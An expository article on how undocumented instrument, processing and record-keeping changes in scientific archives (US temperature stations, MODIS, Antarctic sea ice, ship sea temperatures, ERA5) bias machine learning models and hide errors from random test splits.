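# How undocumented changes in scientific archives mislead machine learning models

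## How archives change and how models learn the change

A scientific archive is a collection of scientific data kept for reuse, usually gathered over many years with changing instruments and methods. Weather services hold station temperatures since the nineteenth century, space agencies hold decades of satellite images, and hospitals hold scans, tissue slides and bedside records. Researchers now train machine learning models on many of these collections. A machine learning model is a program that derives a rule from examples, such as thousands of scans with their diagnoses, instead of following a rule that a person wrote. Long archives are attractive because they contain many examples.

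Scientific archives reflect changes in how their data were produced, as well as changes in nature. Over a few decades, technicians replace thermometers, satellite sensors age, and programmers rewrite the software that turns raw signals into published values. Any of these can change the recorded values even when nature has not changed. A pattern that comes from measurement, processing or record-keeping, rather than from the thing studied, is called an artifact. Ordinary training does not separate artifacts from natural patterns, so a model can learn an artifact if it helps predict the recorded answers.

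### Ways in which the numbers move

The causes can be mundane, as the temperature records of the United States show. *The U.S. Historical Climatology Network Monthly Temperature Data, Version 2* (Menne, Williams and Vose, 2009) describes a network of 1,218 long-lived weather stations, most of them run by volunteers. Before the 1940s, most observers read their thermometers near sunset, but they have since steadily moved to the morning. These thermometers store the highest and lowest temperatures since the last reset. If an observer resets one on a hot afternoon, the same heat can also count towards the next day's maximum. Similarly, cold can count towards two days' minimums after a reset on a cold morning. The move to mornings therefore introduced an artificial cooling into the national average.

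About 850 stations then replaced their glass thermometers with an electronic system, most of them in the mid- and late 1980s. Where the change had a statistically clear effect, recorded maximum temperatures dropped by 0.52 °C on average and minimum temperatures rose by 0.37 °C. Stations also moved. An analyst who used the raw maximum temperatures without adjustment would find a warming of 0.018 °C per decade from 1895 to 2007, compared with 0.064 °C in the adjusted record.

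A sensor can also drift without anyone changing it. MODIS, an imaging instrument on NASA's Terra satellite, degraded as it aged, especially in blue light. Lyapustin, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific impact of MODIS C5 calibration degradation and C6+ improvements*, showed that this decay put false downward trends into several published products, including measures of haze, cloud and vegetation. The MODIS team then recalibrated the data and reprocessed the archive, which means recomputing archived products from earlier measurements with new software or calibration. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Reanalysis of global terrestrial vegetation trends from MODIS products*, compared the old version of the Terra data (Collection 5) with the new one (Collection 6) for the years 2001 to 2015. An index of global greenness fell by 0.14% a year in the old version and rose by 0.28% a year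 in the new one. Zhang and colleagues inferred that sensor decay caused most of the apparent decline in greenness. Their inference is well supported, because the new version also agrees with a second MODIS instrument, on the Aqua satellite, and with a separate vegetation record.

Sometimes people change only the labelling. Freilich and Kesselheim (2025), in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, found that "gender" had become "sex" in a range of US public health datasets. *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025), a forum post for users of federal data, quotes their finding that 114 of 232 datasets were substantially altered, and that the change was logged or otherwise indicated in only 15 of those 114. Euronews (2025) reported that it is unclear whether anyone also altered the numbers. The wording alone could matter, because some people answer a survey differently depending on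 which term it uses.

A missing label can be harder to deal with than a changed one. Provenance, the record of where a data item came from and everything done to it since, is easily lost. In *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection...*, Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026) reused pressure recordings from a laboratory pipeline and found that six of the fifteen series from one sensor had no label for the flow conditions. They inferred the likely labels from the pressures but could not verify them. In particle physics, *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) reports signs that conditions shifted partway through a single data-taking run of the ATLAS detector at CERN, although the run's overall statistics look unremarkable. A new setting for which collisions to keep would explain the shift, but no one can identify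 the cause from the public data.

Imprecise citation makes this worse. Hills, Downs and colleagues (2015), in *The Importance of Data Set Provenance for Science* (Eos), plot two releases of the same global sea level series, which share a general trend but differ considerably in their values. The recommended citation is a fixed article from 2010, so readers of a paper that cites it can't tell which values the paper used. Zhan, Yu and Jia (2026), in *Position*, argue that the problem affects every field that observes its subject indirectly, because a published dataset is the product of many steps of reconstruction and filtering and rarely shows the choices made in them. Foundation models, which are large models trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, inherit those choices from their training data.

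### Undocumented, overlooked and wrongly corrected changes

The damage a change does depends partly on what the archive's keepers recorded in the metadata, such as the instrument, date, software version and calibration used. Menne and colleagues looked for changepoints, dates at which the statistical properties of a record shift abruptly, by comparing each US station with many neighbours. Weather affects a whole region, so a jump at only one station suggests a change at that station. They found around 6,000 jumps in the maximum temperatures and 7,000 in the minimum temperatures, or about one for every 15 to 20 years of station data. About half of the jumps had no entry in the station histories.

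Documentation does not help much if users don't see it. Lyapustin and colleagues wrote their paper partly as a warning, because the old MODIS version was to stay in production alongside the new one for another year. Three years later, Zhang and colleagues still had to advise that studies based only on the old Terra data might need re-evaluation. Whether a change counts as undocumented can depend on the date of the study. The sensor's decay was an undocumented change for studies that came out before the warnings, but analysts who used the old version afterwards had overlooked a documented one.

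Corrections can also introduce errors. The first version of the US temperature dataset applied the same average adjustment to all stations that had switched to electronic thermometers. Only about 40% of the affected series turned out to have a significant shift, so the adjustment was too large. After the mid-1990s, cooling from later instrument changes happened to offset this error, making it seem to disappear. That cooling went uncorrected because nobody had updated the station histories.

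The same version corrected only documented changes. In the minimum temperatures those leaned downwards while the undocumented ones leaned upwards, so repairing just the documented half put a warming into the record that did not belong there. (A separate adjustment for the growth of cities then removed much of it again.)

### How a model learns a shortcut

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that its outputs match the recorded answers as closely as possible. Researchers then score the model on test data, which are records they held back from training. In a random split, they divide the records by chance, so the training and test sets contain the same instruments, sites and years. In a grouped split, each instrument, site or period appears in only one of the two sets. Two common scores for yes-or-no questions are accuracy, the share of correct answers, and AUROC, the chance that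 the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training archive for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with the same layout easily, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and shape. It had learned to use position, and the training data contained nothing to show that shape was the intended feature. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital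 an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image. It scored reasonably well by using how common pneumonia was at each hospital, but failed on scans from new hospitals. Tumour slides carry similar hospital signatures.

This failure is easy to confuse with overfitting, but Ntampaka, Ho and Nord (2021) distinguish the two in *Building Trustworthy Machine Learning Models for Astronomy*. An overfit model has learned the noise in its training data, so it does badly on test data, where the noise is different. The paper contrasts this with an image classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's copyright stamp. Such a model can do very well on test data that also has the stamp.

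How much a model relies on an artifact depends on how closely the artifact tracks the answer. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, recompressed the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, with 22 different JPEG settings. People can hardly see the differences between them. The researchers tied each object category to one setting, with a strength they could vary from none to complete. Weak ties did not noticeably reduce the models' accuracy on unaltered test photographs. Strong ties did reduce it, but they raised accuracy on test photographs with the same tie built in.

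Available shortcuts do not always help a model predict, though. In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) trained models to guess from a material's chemical description who had published it, where and when, and then predicted the material's properties from those guesses alone. The guesses were useless for predicting battery capacity. For perovskite solar cells, a model using only the guesses identified the most efficient 10% with an accuracy of 0.900, compared with 0.899 for a model that used the chemistry directly. These similar accuracies are weaker evidence than they seem, because answering "no" for every cell would also be right about 90% of the time, and Jablonka notes that the effect depends on the choice of score.

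### The two-detector example

A hypothetical archive holds 500 positive and 500 negative records from two detectors, and the new detector reads higher than the old one by a constant amount.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| New detector | 100 | 400 | 500 |

If a model learns only the offset, its best rule is to label every record from the old detector positive and every record from the new one negative. That is right for 400 old positives and 400 new negatives, or 80% of the 1,000 records. A random split keeps these proportions, so a test set of 200 records will have about 80 old positives, 20 old negatives, 20 new positives and 80 new negatives. The model will get about 160 of them right, which is again 80%.

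The AUROC over the whole archive looks just as good, at 0.80. In a fraction 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of positive–negative pairs, the positive comes from the old detector and the negative from the new one, and the model ranks all these pairs correctly. In another 0.32, both records come from the same detector and tie. Each tie counts as half, so the total is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

Now the laboratory retires the old detector, so all future records come from the new one. Half of these records are positive, but the model labels them all negative, so its accuracy is 50%.

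Computing the AUROC separately for each detector would have revealed the problem. The model gives every record from the same detector the same score, so every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5. Computing accuracy separately would not have revealed it. Accuracy is 80% for both detectors, because 400 of the 500 records from each belong to the class the model always predicts for that detector.

A random split cannot reveal the problem because a sound model can get the same score as one that relies on the detector. A sound model might ignore the detector and use the real signal well enough to classify 80% of positives and 80% of negatives correctly from either machine. It would score 80% on the random split and still score 80% after the old detector was gone. More test records or repeated random splits would only estimate that 80% more precisely. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) make the general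 point in *Model validation in machine learning* that repetition reduces the effect of chance but cannot turn a test on known subjects into a test on new ones.

A grouped split distinguishes the two models. If the training set contains only records from the old detector, every record in it has the same offset, so a model that relies only on the offset can do no better than label everything positive. That is correct for 100 of the 500 records from the new detector, or 20%. A model that had learned the real signal would still score 80%.

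### Three kinds of harm

An artifact can give a model a shortcut to use in place of the signal, bias the target values the model learns to copy, or introduce flaws into the test set that hide errors. These problems need different remedies.

The two-detector model relies entirely on a shortcut instead of the signal. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) sets up a similar case with chest X-rays, selecting images so that every patient with an enlarged heart was X-rayed from front to back and every healthy patient from back to front. The experiment then swaps the views but keeps the diagnoses the same. A model that had learned only the view would now be wrong on every image, even if its earlier results had been steady.

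A model can copy a bias from its target values, the recorded answers it is trained to predict, without learning any shortcut. Each target is *y* = *y*\* + *b*, where *y*\* is the true value and *b* is the artifact. A model trained to minimise squared error approaches the average of *y* for a given input, which is the average of *y*\* plus the average of *b*. Random errors that average zero cancel out as records accumulate, but a steady *b* remains. The better the model fits the targets, the more closely it reproduces *b*. A model trained to predict greenness from the old MODIS version would have learned that the planet was browning.

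If every record went through the same faulty step, no split of the archive, grouped or random, will reveal the error, because the test answers contain the same *b*. Detecting it requires an outside measurement, such as the one the Aqua satellite provided for Terra. Similarly, weather models trained on ERA5, a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather that combines archived observations with a physics-based forecast model), can learn its errors without tests on held-out ERA5 data revealing them.

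A flawed test set distorts the score, whatever the model has learned. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, study leakage, a spurious relationship between inputs and answers that arises from how people collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. They gathered reports of it from 17 fields, affecting 329 papers, and regard that as a lower bound. One form they list is a test set that does not come from the population the scientists make their claim about.

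The pipeline recordings show how large this effect can be. An earlier study tested a leak detector on later stretches of recordings from flow conditions that were already in the training data. Suleiman and colleagues got 93.3% accuracy with the same test design. When they held out one whole flow condition at a time and withheld the flow rates as inputs, accuracy fell to 59.1% and the false-alarm rate rose from zero to 34.1%. When they made the two changes separately, the new split alone lowered accuracy to 62.6%, so the test design accounts for nearly all of the drop. Every other type of classifier they tried also lost accuracy.

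Which data to hold out depends on what will be new when someone uses the model. Baygin and colleagues advise deciding first whether that will be a patient, a device or a hospital, and then choosing the split. For time series, *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) recommends test data from a different period, far enough from the training period that neighbouring values do not resemble each other. It also asks researchers to report whether the test data came from the same laboratory, instrument or batch. They can report the instrument only if someone recorded it. In the US temperature records, half of the jumps are undocumented, so analysts cannot use the station histories to group data by those changes.

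## Undocumented breaks in ocean temperature and sea ice records

Undocumented changes can mislead even a model as simple as a straight line fitted to a series of measurements. This happened with the satellite record of Antarctic sea ice, where two versions of the same dataset gave very different slopes for the same years.

### The 1991 jump in Antarctic sea ice

Satellites have monitored sea ice since late 1978 by measuring the microwaves that the surface emits. Ice usually emits more strongly than open water at the same temperature, but warm surfaces also emit more strongly than cold ones, so a single channel cannot distinguish cold ice from warm water. Algorithms therefore combine several channels to estimate how much of each grid cell is ice. Sea ice extent is the total area of cells with more than 15% ice. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center developed Bootstrap, a widely used algorithm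 unrelated to the statistical method of the same name.

No sensor lasts for decades, so the Bootstrap record joins data from five satellites, with handovers in 1987, 1991, 1995 and 2008. Each sensor differs slightly from the one before, so analysts adjust the algorithm until the new sensor's estimates match the old one's as closely as possible for the period when both were working. Walter Meier, one of the scientists who found the jump, described this process in The Conversation's *Data error discovery slows trend of growing Antarctic sea ice* (2014). A mistake in this adjustment shifts all the later values relative to the earlier ones.

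The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, used Bootstrap data in its 2007 and 2013 reports. The trend in Antarctic sea ice was 5,600 ± 9,200 km² a year in the 2007 report, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 16,500 ± 3,500 km² a year in the 2013 report. In *A spurious jump in the satellite record*, Eisenman, Meier and Norris (2014) showed that most of this increase came from a change of dataset version. Researchers had generally attributed it to the extra years of data. NASA had reprocessed the whole record in 2007, but Eisenman, Meier and Norris obtained a copy of the old version. For 1979 to 2005, the period used in the 2007 report, the new version gives a trend of 14,100 km² a year instead of 5,600.

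They then subtracted Version 1 from Version 2, month by month. Version 2 was lower in nearly every month before December 1991, when the F11 satellite took over from F8, and higher in nearly every month afterwards. The step between the two periods was about 160,000 km².

A step of this size is enough to explain the change in trend. If a step of height *s* occurs after a fraction *f* of a record lasting *T* years, it changes the slope of the fitted line by 6*sf*(1 − *f*)/*T*. Here *s* is 160,000 km², *T* is 27 years and *f* is 13/27, so the slope changes by about 8,900 km² a year, close to the 8,500 km² a year by which the two versions differ. The step changed the slope so much partly because it fell near the middle of the record, where *f*(1 − *f*) is largest.

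Subtracting one version from the other could not show which was wrong. If each version is the true extent plus an error, the subtraction cancels the true extent and leaves *e*₂ − *e*₁, the difference between the errors. A step in that difference could be a new error in Version 2 or an old error that Version 2 had removed. Eisenman and colleagues also compared both versions with the output of a second NASA algorithm, but the differences were too noisy to identify the faulty version. Users knew the data had been reprocessed, and the documentation described adjustments to match a newer sensor and a change in the channels used for the Antarctic, but it did not mention the 1991 splice.

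Later evidence favours Version 2. According to Scientific American's *Error Discovered in Antarctic Sea-Ice Record* (2014), Josefino Comiso, the NASA scientist who maintains the dataset, concluded that he had introduced the mistake into the old version and later corrected it without knowing. In *Positive Trend in the Antarctic Sea Ice Cover* (2017), Comiso, Gersten and colleagues explained that the mistake arose because Version 1 had not allowed for a calibration change between the F8 and F11 satellites. They reprocessed the record again and checked the splice by comparing ice extents from two weeks in December 1991 when both satellites were working. The two extents differed by 0.1% on average. A 160,000 km² error would be about 0.8% of even the record winter extent of 20 million km², so the check could have revealed it.

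The dataset's own producers ran this check, and they tested their newest processing, so the result supports Version 2 only indirectly. That processing also lowered the trend for 1978 to 2015 from 2.2% to 1.7% per decade, which is still clearly positive. This time the US National Snow and Ice Data Center documented the change, listing a new method for joining F8 to F11 in its release notes for Version 3 of the Bootstrap data.

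### Buckets and engine intakes

Sea temperature records go back much further than satellites, and they depend on how ships' crews took the measurements. For decades, crews hauled up a bucket of seawater and measured its temperature on deck. Later, many ships measured the water drawn into the engine room. Bucket readings tend to be too cold because water evaporates from the bucket, and engine-room readings tend to be too warm because the ship heats the water. These errors are often several tenths of a degree, which is large compared with the ocean warming of roughly 0.8 to 1.0 °C since the late nineteenth century.

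The type of bucket also affects the temperature reading. Water in a canvas bucket left on deck for three minutes in typical weather can be about 0.5 °C colder than water in a wooden one. Chan and Huybers (2019) point out that details such as the bucket's type, size and time on deck are mostly unavailable. Dataset producers therefore often assume just two bucket types and estimate when ships changed from one to the other. If they get the date wrong, they apply the wrong correction to thousands of readings.

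An especially abrupt change came during the Second World War, when ships switched to engine-room readings, which made the ocean look too warm from 1941 to 1945. Dataset producers have known about this bias for years, but their corrections have often been too small.

### Japanese readings cut to whole degrees

Some errors arose long after the voyages. The main archive of ship observations, the International Comprehensive Ocean-Atmosphere Data Set (ICOADS), still divides its records into "decks", named after the decks of punch cards that once held them. *Correcting datasets leads to more homogeneous early-twentieth-century sea surface warming* (Chan, Kent and colleagues, 2019) groups bucket readings by country and deck. It then compares readings from different groups taken within 300 km and two days of each other, which gives 6.1 million comparisons for 1908 to 1941.

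Japanese readings from the North Pacific showed no clear offset up to 1930 but were 0.28 °C too cold from 1935 to 1941. Their final digits suggested that dropped tenths of a degree were the cause. Before 1932, the temperatures were in tenths of a degree, with a pattern typical of whole Fahrenheit values converted to Celsius. From 1933 to 1941, nearly all of them came from deck 118 and were in whole degrees Celsius. According to ECO Magazine's *Correcting Historic Measurements Reveals a Simpler Pattern of Ocean Warming*, the US Air Force dropped the tenths when it digitised these records in the 1960s.

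The deck's reference manual confirms the truncation, so the change was documented but users had overlooked it. *Addressing the World War 2 Warm Anomaly in HadSST.4.2.0.0* (Sandford and Rayner, 2026) quotes the manual's instruction that "1/10°C values are dropped and punched in whole °C". If every final digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely, dropping it lowers the average reading by 0.45 °C. Chan and colleagues expected a drop of 0.46 °C based on the digits in the earlier deck but measured 0.35 ± 0.07 °C, perhaps because other differences between the decks offset part of the error.

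Comparing the sea readings with night-time air temperatures from the same ships would not have exposed the fault, because the air temperatures had lost their decimals too. Sandford and Rayner describe a second fault, in deck 119, which holds Japanese readings from the 1950s and early 1960s. An internal Met Office note from 1989 records that someone had calculated these sea temperatures from air temperatures and a truncated air–sea difference. The truncation made them 0.25 °C too low on average wherever the sea was warmer than the air, though the effect on the global average is too small to notice. The surviving manual for the deck doesn't describe the calculation.

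Correcting the offsets between groups raised the estimate of 1908–1941 warming in the North Pacific from 0.31 to 0.55 °C, mostly because of the Japanese data, and lowered it in the North Atlantic from 0.85 to 0.65 °C. This narrowed a gap between the two oceans that had looked like evidence of large natural swings in climate. Land stations support the Pacific correction, which changed the sea trend in the northwest Pacific from −0.06 to 0.34 °C, close to the 0.33 °C on neighbouring land. Agreement is weaker in the northwest Atlantic, where the corrected sea trend is still twice the land trend. One of the main Atlantic corrections is to a German deck (a batch of ship records) whose temperatures are too warm, and no one has found a documented reason for that.

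### Comparing the ocean with the land

A larger error may affect the decades before the truncated readings. Sippel, Kent and colleagues (2024), in *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations*, looked for it using climate simulations, where the true global average temperature is known. For each month from 1850 to 2020, they kept only the simulated temperatures at places where real observations existed, once for land stations and once for ships, and added realistic measurement errors. They then trained a statistical model to predict the global average from these temperatures.

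The model's prediction is a weighted sum, *ŷ* = Σ*wᵢxᵢ*, where *xᵢ* is the temperature anomaly in grid cell *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, which stops the prediction from depending too heavily on a few noisy cells. The researchers then put in the real observations, which gave one history of global temperature from land data alone and another from ocean data alone.

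The two histories agree well on long-term warming. Between 1850–1900 and 2011–2020, the land data imply a rise of 1.06 °C and the ocean data 1.10 °C. But from about 1900 to 1930, the ocean-based history is on average 0.26 °C colder than the land-based one. No other period shows a lasting mismatch.

Sippel and colleagues then tested whether the ocean could have been that cold. They ran the same procedure on 602 climate simulations, and natural variability never produced such a large gap for so long. The mismatch also appears in 99 coastal grid cells that have both land and sea readings, so it does not depend on estimating temperatures far from any thermometer. Reconstructions from natural archives such as corals and tree rings show little global change between 1871–1890 and 1901–1920, whereas the ocean-based history shows a cooling outside the range of those reconstructions. In the tropics,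 corals show regional cooling only in the western Atlantic.

A plausible cause is that the mix of national fleets in the archive changed rapidly in these decades, and the fleets' readings differed. Readings thought to come mainly from American ships were the coldest, and US instructions from 1906 told observers to keep the thermometer in the sample on deck for at least three minutes. *Re‐Evaluating Historical Sea Surface Temperature Data Sets* (Chan, Gebbie and Huybers, 2025) found further evidence in the daily temperature cycle, which differs in readings from poorly insulated buckets. This cycle suggests that most ships had switched from wooden to canvas buckets by the early 1900s, about two decades earlier than dataset producers usually assume. Corrections that assume too many wooden buckets would leave the ocean temperatures too low.

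The 0.26 °C may not all be an artifact. Volcanic eruptions and natural variability made some of those years cold. Land records also contain errors, for example from changes in how stations sheltered their thermometers, although these are smaller and less systematic. The climate simulations could share a flaw that makes them link land and ocean temperatures too closely. Night-time air temperatures measured on ships also show a cold spell, which bucket errors cannot directly explain, though it ends around 1915. Sippel and colleagues conclude that leftover bias probably causes part of the gap. Their finding lowers estimates of warming from 1900 to 1940 but does not change estimates of total warming since the nineteenth century.

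### What the newest datasets correct

*Choosing the Right Sea Surface Temperature Dataset* (Chan, Kent and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ocean datasets. Its co-authors include producers of all four datasets in the table below. The wartime figures come from Sandford and Rayner.

| Dataset | Japanese truncation | Excess warmth, 1941–1945 | Cold bias, about 1900–1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HadSST.4.2 (UK) | Corrected | 0.11 °C | No specific correction |
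| COBE-SST3 (Japan) | Corrected | Near zero | Adjusted towards land data |
| DCSST (US and UK researchers) | Corrected | Near zero | Adjusted towards land data |
| ERSSTv6 (US) | No specific correction | 0.20 °C | No specific correction |

The UK figure was 0.21 °C before the 2026 revision. Sandford and Rayner lowered it by assuming that engine-room readings before 1950 were 0.2 to 0.5 °C too warm. They derived that range from an earlier estimate of how warm the war years were, so the revised dataset's agreement with the estimate is not independent confirmation. Land temperatures are a better check. They dip in 1942 and 1943, as does the revised ocean record but not the previous version. Adding 0.45 °C to the readings in deck 118 also raised the global ocean average for the 1930s by about 0.1 °C.

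Sandford and Rayner object to adjusting ocean data towards land data. Doing so makes the two records dependent on each other and can make the remaining uncertainty look smaller than it is. Once a producer has fitted the ocean to the land, a comparison like Sippel's can no longer test either record independently. Keeping the records separate, however, leaves the early cold bias in place for now. Agreement among datasets does not reliably show that they are correct, since all the ocean datasets in the last IPCC assessment had the cold anomaly and shared much of their source data.

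Many researchers have not yet adopted the corrected versions. HadISST1, released in 2003, was still among the most cited ocean temperature datasets in 2025, although it lacks corrections for ship readings after 1950 and so understates recent warming.

### Consequences for models trained on these records

A better method for filling gaps cannot be expected to correct the readings it starts from, and two results show directly that machine learning can preserve these artifacts. Sippel and colleagues repeated their comparison with a machine-learning method that fills in the unobserved parts of the temperature map, and the ocean-based result was again colder than the land-based one, by 0.20 °C. ERSSTv6 uses a neural network to fill gaps more skilfully than the previous version did, but it keeps the excess wartime warmth and the exaggerated contrast between the Atlantic and the Pacific.

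Other evidence comes from physics-based models, which calculate the behaviour of the atmosphere instead of learning it from examples. Lenssen, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in Historical SSTs Propagate to Key Metrics of Radiative Balance*, ran the same atmospheric model with two sets of ocean temperatures. The set with more complete corrections produced more realistic temperature trends on land. This confirms that errors in ocean temperatures can spread to other variables, but the experiment did not measure how those errors affect a trained model.

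The following effects on machine learning models are inferences. If a model takes ocean temperatures as inputs, errors in them pass into its predictions. For a weighted sum like Sippel's, with weights *wᵢ*, input errors *bᵢ* shift the prediction by Σ*wᵢbᵢ*. A more complex model could amplify or dampen the errors. If ocean temperature is the target, a model trained on uncorrected data could learn that the North Pacific cooled in the late 1930s. As with the old MODIS greenness data, a random split into training and test sets would not reveal the mistake.

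Models of slow climate swings are probably at greater risk, because a century of data contains only a few swings that last decades, so a single false swing can make up a large share of the examples. A model trained on Version 1 of the sea ice record would have had to fit a false drop of about 160,000 km² in December 1991. Holding out the years after 1991 for testing might have revealed a steady error in the model's predictions, but the researchers could easily have mistaken it for a real change in the ice.

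Errors in ocean temperature records could affect a weather model trained on an atmospheric reanalysis, even if its developers never handle ship data. Reanalyses such as ERA5 take their sea temperatures from outside datasets, often from the same families as those in the table.

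## The ERA5 weather record and the forecasting models trained on it

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces ERA5, a global record of temperature, wind, humidity and many other quantities for every hour since 1940, on a grid with cells about 31 km wide. Except for sea temperatures, ECMWF calculates most of the values from weather observations and a forecast model. Most cells had no instrument in them at most hours, so most of the values are estimates.

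### How ERA5 blends forecasts and observations

ECMWF reconstructs past weather in 12-hour windows, from 09 to 21 UTC and from 21 to 09 UTC. For each window, its software starts with a short forecast that continues from the previous window, called the background. It then adjusts the background to fit the observations from the whole window, allowing for the expected errors in both. Meteorologists call this process data assimilation and its result the analysis. ECMWF's main method, 4D-Var, compares each observation with the forecast for the time of that observation.

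ECMWF used one version of its forecasting software for the whole record, so software updates do not cause jumps in the data. But the number of observations grew from about 0.75 million a day in 1979 to about 24 million a day in 2019, according to *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast* (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026).

More observations can shift the analysis even when every instrument is accurate. In a simplified case with a single value, the analysis is *a* = (1 − *k*)*f* + *ko*, where *f* is the forecast, *o* is the observation and *k* is the weight of the observation, between 0 and 1. If the forecasts are too dry by *m* on average and the observations have no average error, the analysis is too dry by (1 − *k*)*m* on average. Suppose *m* is 2 mm of water and a new satellite raises *k* from 0.3 to 0.6. The average dry error in the analysis then falls from 1.4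 mm to 0.8 mm. The newer values are more accurate, but the record shows a moistening of 0.6 mm that never happened.

Machine-learned weather models need many pairs of complete weather maps a few hours apart. Station and satellite observations have gaps, but ERA5 provides decades of complete maps with many variables under an open licence. *HourGlass* (Clare, Gahlen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most machine-learned weather models train on ERA5. Developers usually test their models against it too.

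### Late temperature reports from Ethiopia

One such model is GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. Repeating this step produces a 10-day forecast in under a minute. Christensen and colleagues were studying GraphCast's errors when they found an error in ERA5.

They started GraphCast from ERA5 every six hours from 2014 to 2016 and compared each six-hour forecast with the ERA5 value for the same time. On some days, GraphCast's 06 UTC temperatures over the Ethiopian Highlands were up to 5 °C colder than ERA5's, across an area about 1,000 km wide. This happened on 23 and 25 January 2016, for example, but not on the surrounding days. The ERA5 temperatures jumped on these days, but the GraphCast forecasts did not.

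The evidence suggests that the jumps were not real weather that GraphCast failed to predict. ECMWF's physics-based forecasts did not contain them either. Cloud, rain, evaporation and sunlight were no different on the affected days, and neither the ground temperature nor the air temperature higher up jumped with the surface air temperature. The ECMWF scientists on the team then traced the jumps to the way ERA5 handles late weather reports.

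ERA5 uses a simpler procedure than 4D-Var for the air temperature two metres above the ground. At 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC, the procedure compares station readings with the background. It estimates the background temperature at each station, corrects for differences in altitude, and rejects any reading that differs from the background by more than 7.5 °C. The limit is wide because a correct reading from a mountain valley can differ a lot from the average of a 31 km cell. The procedure then adjusts each cell by a weighted sum over the 50 nearest stations, Σ*wᵢdᵢ*, where *dᵢ* is the difference between reading and background at station *i* and *wᵢ* is that station's weight.

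If a station has no report for the hour, the procedure takes the nearest one within three hours, or the later one if two are equally near, but still compares it with the background forecast for the original hour. A cluster of Ethiopian stations often miss the 06 UTC report (9 a.m. local time) and report at 09 UTC (noon). When this happens, the procedure compares a noon temperature with a forecast for 9 a.m.

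Suppose the forecast for 9 a.m. is 16 °C. On a sunny day, the noon reading might be 25 °C, and the check rejects it because it differs from the forecast by 9 °C. On a cloudy day, the noon reading might be 22.5 °C, which differs by only 6.5 °C. That reading passes, and the procedure treats ordinary morning warming as an error in the forecast. Consistent with this, Christensen and colleagues found that the jumps are more likely on days when the temperature varies less. Many of the stations also report at 03 UTC, but the rule gives priority to the later report, so the error is always on the warm side.

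ERA5 assumes typical errors of 1.5 °C in the background and 2 °C in the readings. In the simplest case, a single station has a weight of 1.5²/(1.5² + 2²) = 0.36 at its own location, so a reading 6.5 °C above the background would raise the analysis there by 2.3 °C. If *n* stations close together share the same background error, their combined weight is 1.5²*n*/(1.5²*n* + 2²). For four stations this is 0.69, which would raise the analysis by 4.5 °C. The formula assumes that the stations' errors are independent, but stations that all report three hours late are wrong in the same direction. Few other stations can correct them, because only 20 to 30 readings typically constrain the analysis over an area of about 700 by 700 km.

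Christensen and colleagues counted an error event when GraphCast's average temperature over a box covering much of Ethiopia was more than 1.5 °C below ERA5's. The table shows the share of dates with an event at 06 UTC and the share at 00 UTC, the next most affected hour. At 12 and 18 UTC, the share never exceeded 0.3%.

| Years | Dates with an event at 06 UTC | Dates with an event at 00 UTC |
|---|---|---|
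| 1980 | 8.0% | 1.1% |
| 1990 | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| 2000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 2010 | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 2014–16 | 7.2% | 1.5% |

The paper's abstract gives a rate of about 7% at 06 UTC across the whole record, but that figure fits only 1980 and 2014–16. The year 2000 had two events, compared with 29 in 1980. Four single years are a small sample of the decades before 2014, and the reason for the variation is unknown. Maps of the earlier years show many other unexplained discrepancies.

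ECMWF had documented the procedure, but no one had documented the error it caused in Ethiopia until this study. ERA5's published uncertainty estimate, which comes from ten parallel analyses at lower resolution, was only slightly higher when the errors were large. It was 0.51 °C for the group of days with the largest errors, around 3 °C, and about 0.45 °C for other days. Many model developers would not have seen even this small difference, because WeatherBench, a widely used collection of ERA5 data for training and testing, left out the uncertainty estimates.

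Christensen and colleagues recommend comparing each late report with a forecast for its own time, or at least using the 03 and 09 UTC reports together so that their errors partly cancel. ECMWF is working on a more thorough solution, which is to bring these temperatures into 4D-Var. The same error affects ECMWF's current operational analysis, so it can also enter forecasts that start from today's weather.

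### How GraphCast responded to the error

GraphCast was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, including the faulty fields. Training weighted two-metre temperature as heavily as a whole three-dimensional variable, such as air temperature at all 37 levels combined, so errors in two-metre temperature could have an unusually large influence.

Christensen and colleagues suspected that occasional warm jumps in ERA5 might have led GraphCast to forecast slightly too high a temperature every day. To check, they removed the error events and measured the bias on the remaining days, when they considered ERA5 reliable. On those days, GraphCast's 06 UTC forecasts for the region were 0.14 °C too warm on average.

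To see whether this was unusual, they drew a million random boxes of the same size from around the world and kept the 186,000 or so that contained only land. The Ethiopian bias was at the 98.8th percentile, which is significantly warm at the 5% level. However, GraphCast tends to be slightly too cold over land, and 9.3% of the boxes had a cold bias of at least 0.14 °C. The Ethiopian bias is therefore unusually large for a warm bias, but about one land box in ten had a warm or cold bias at least as large.

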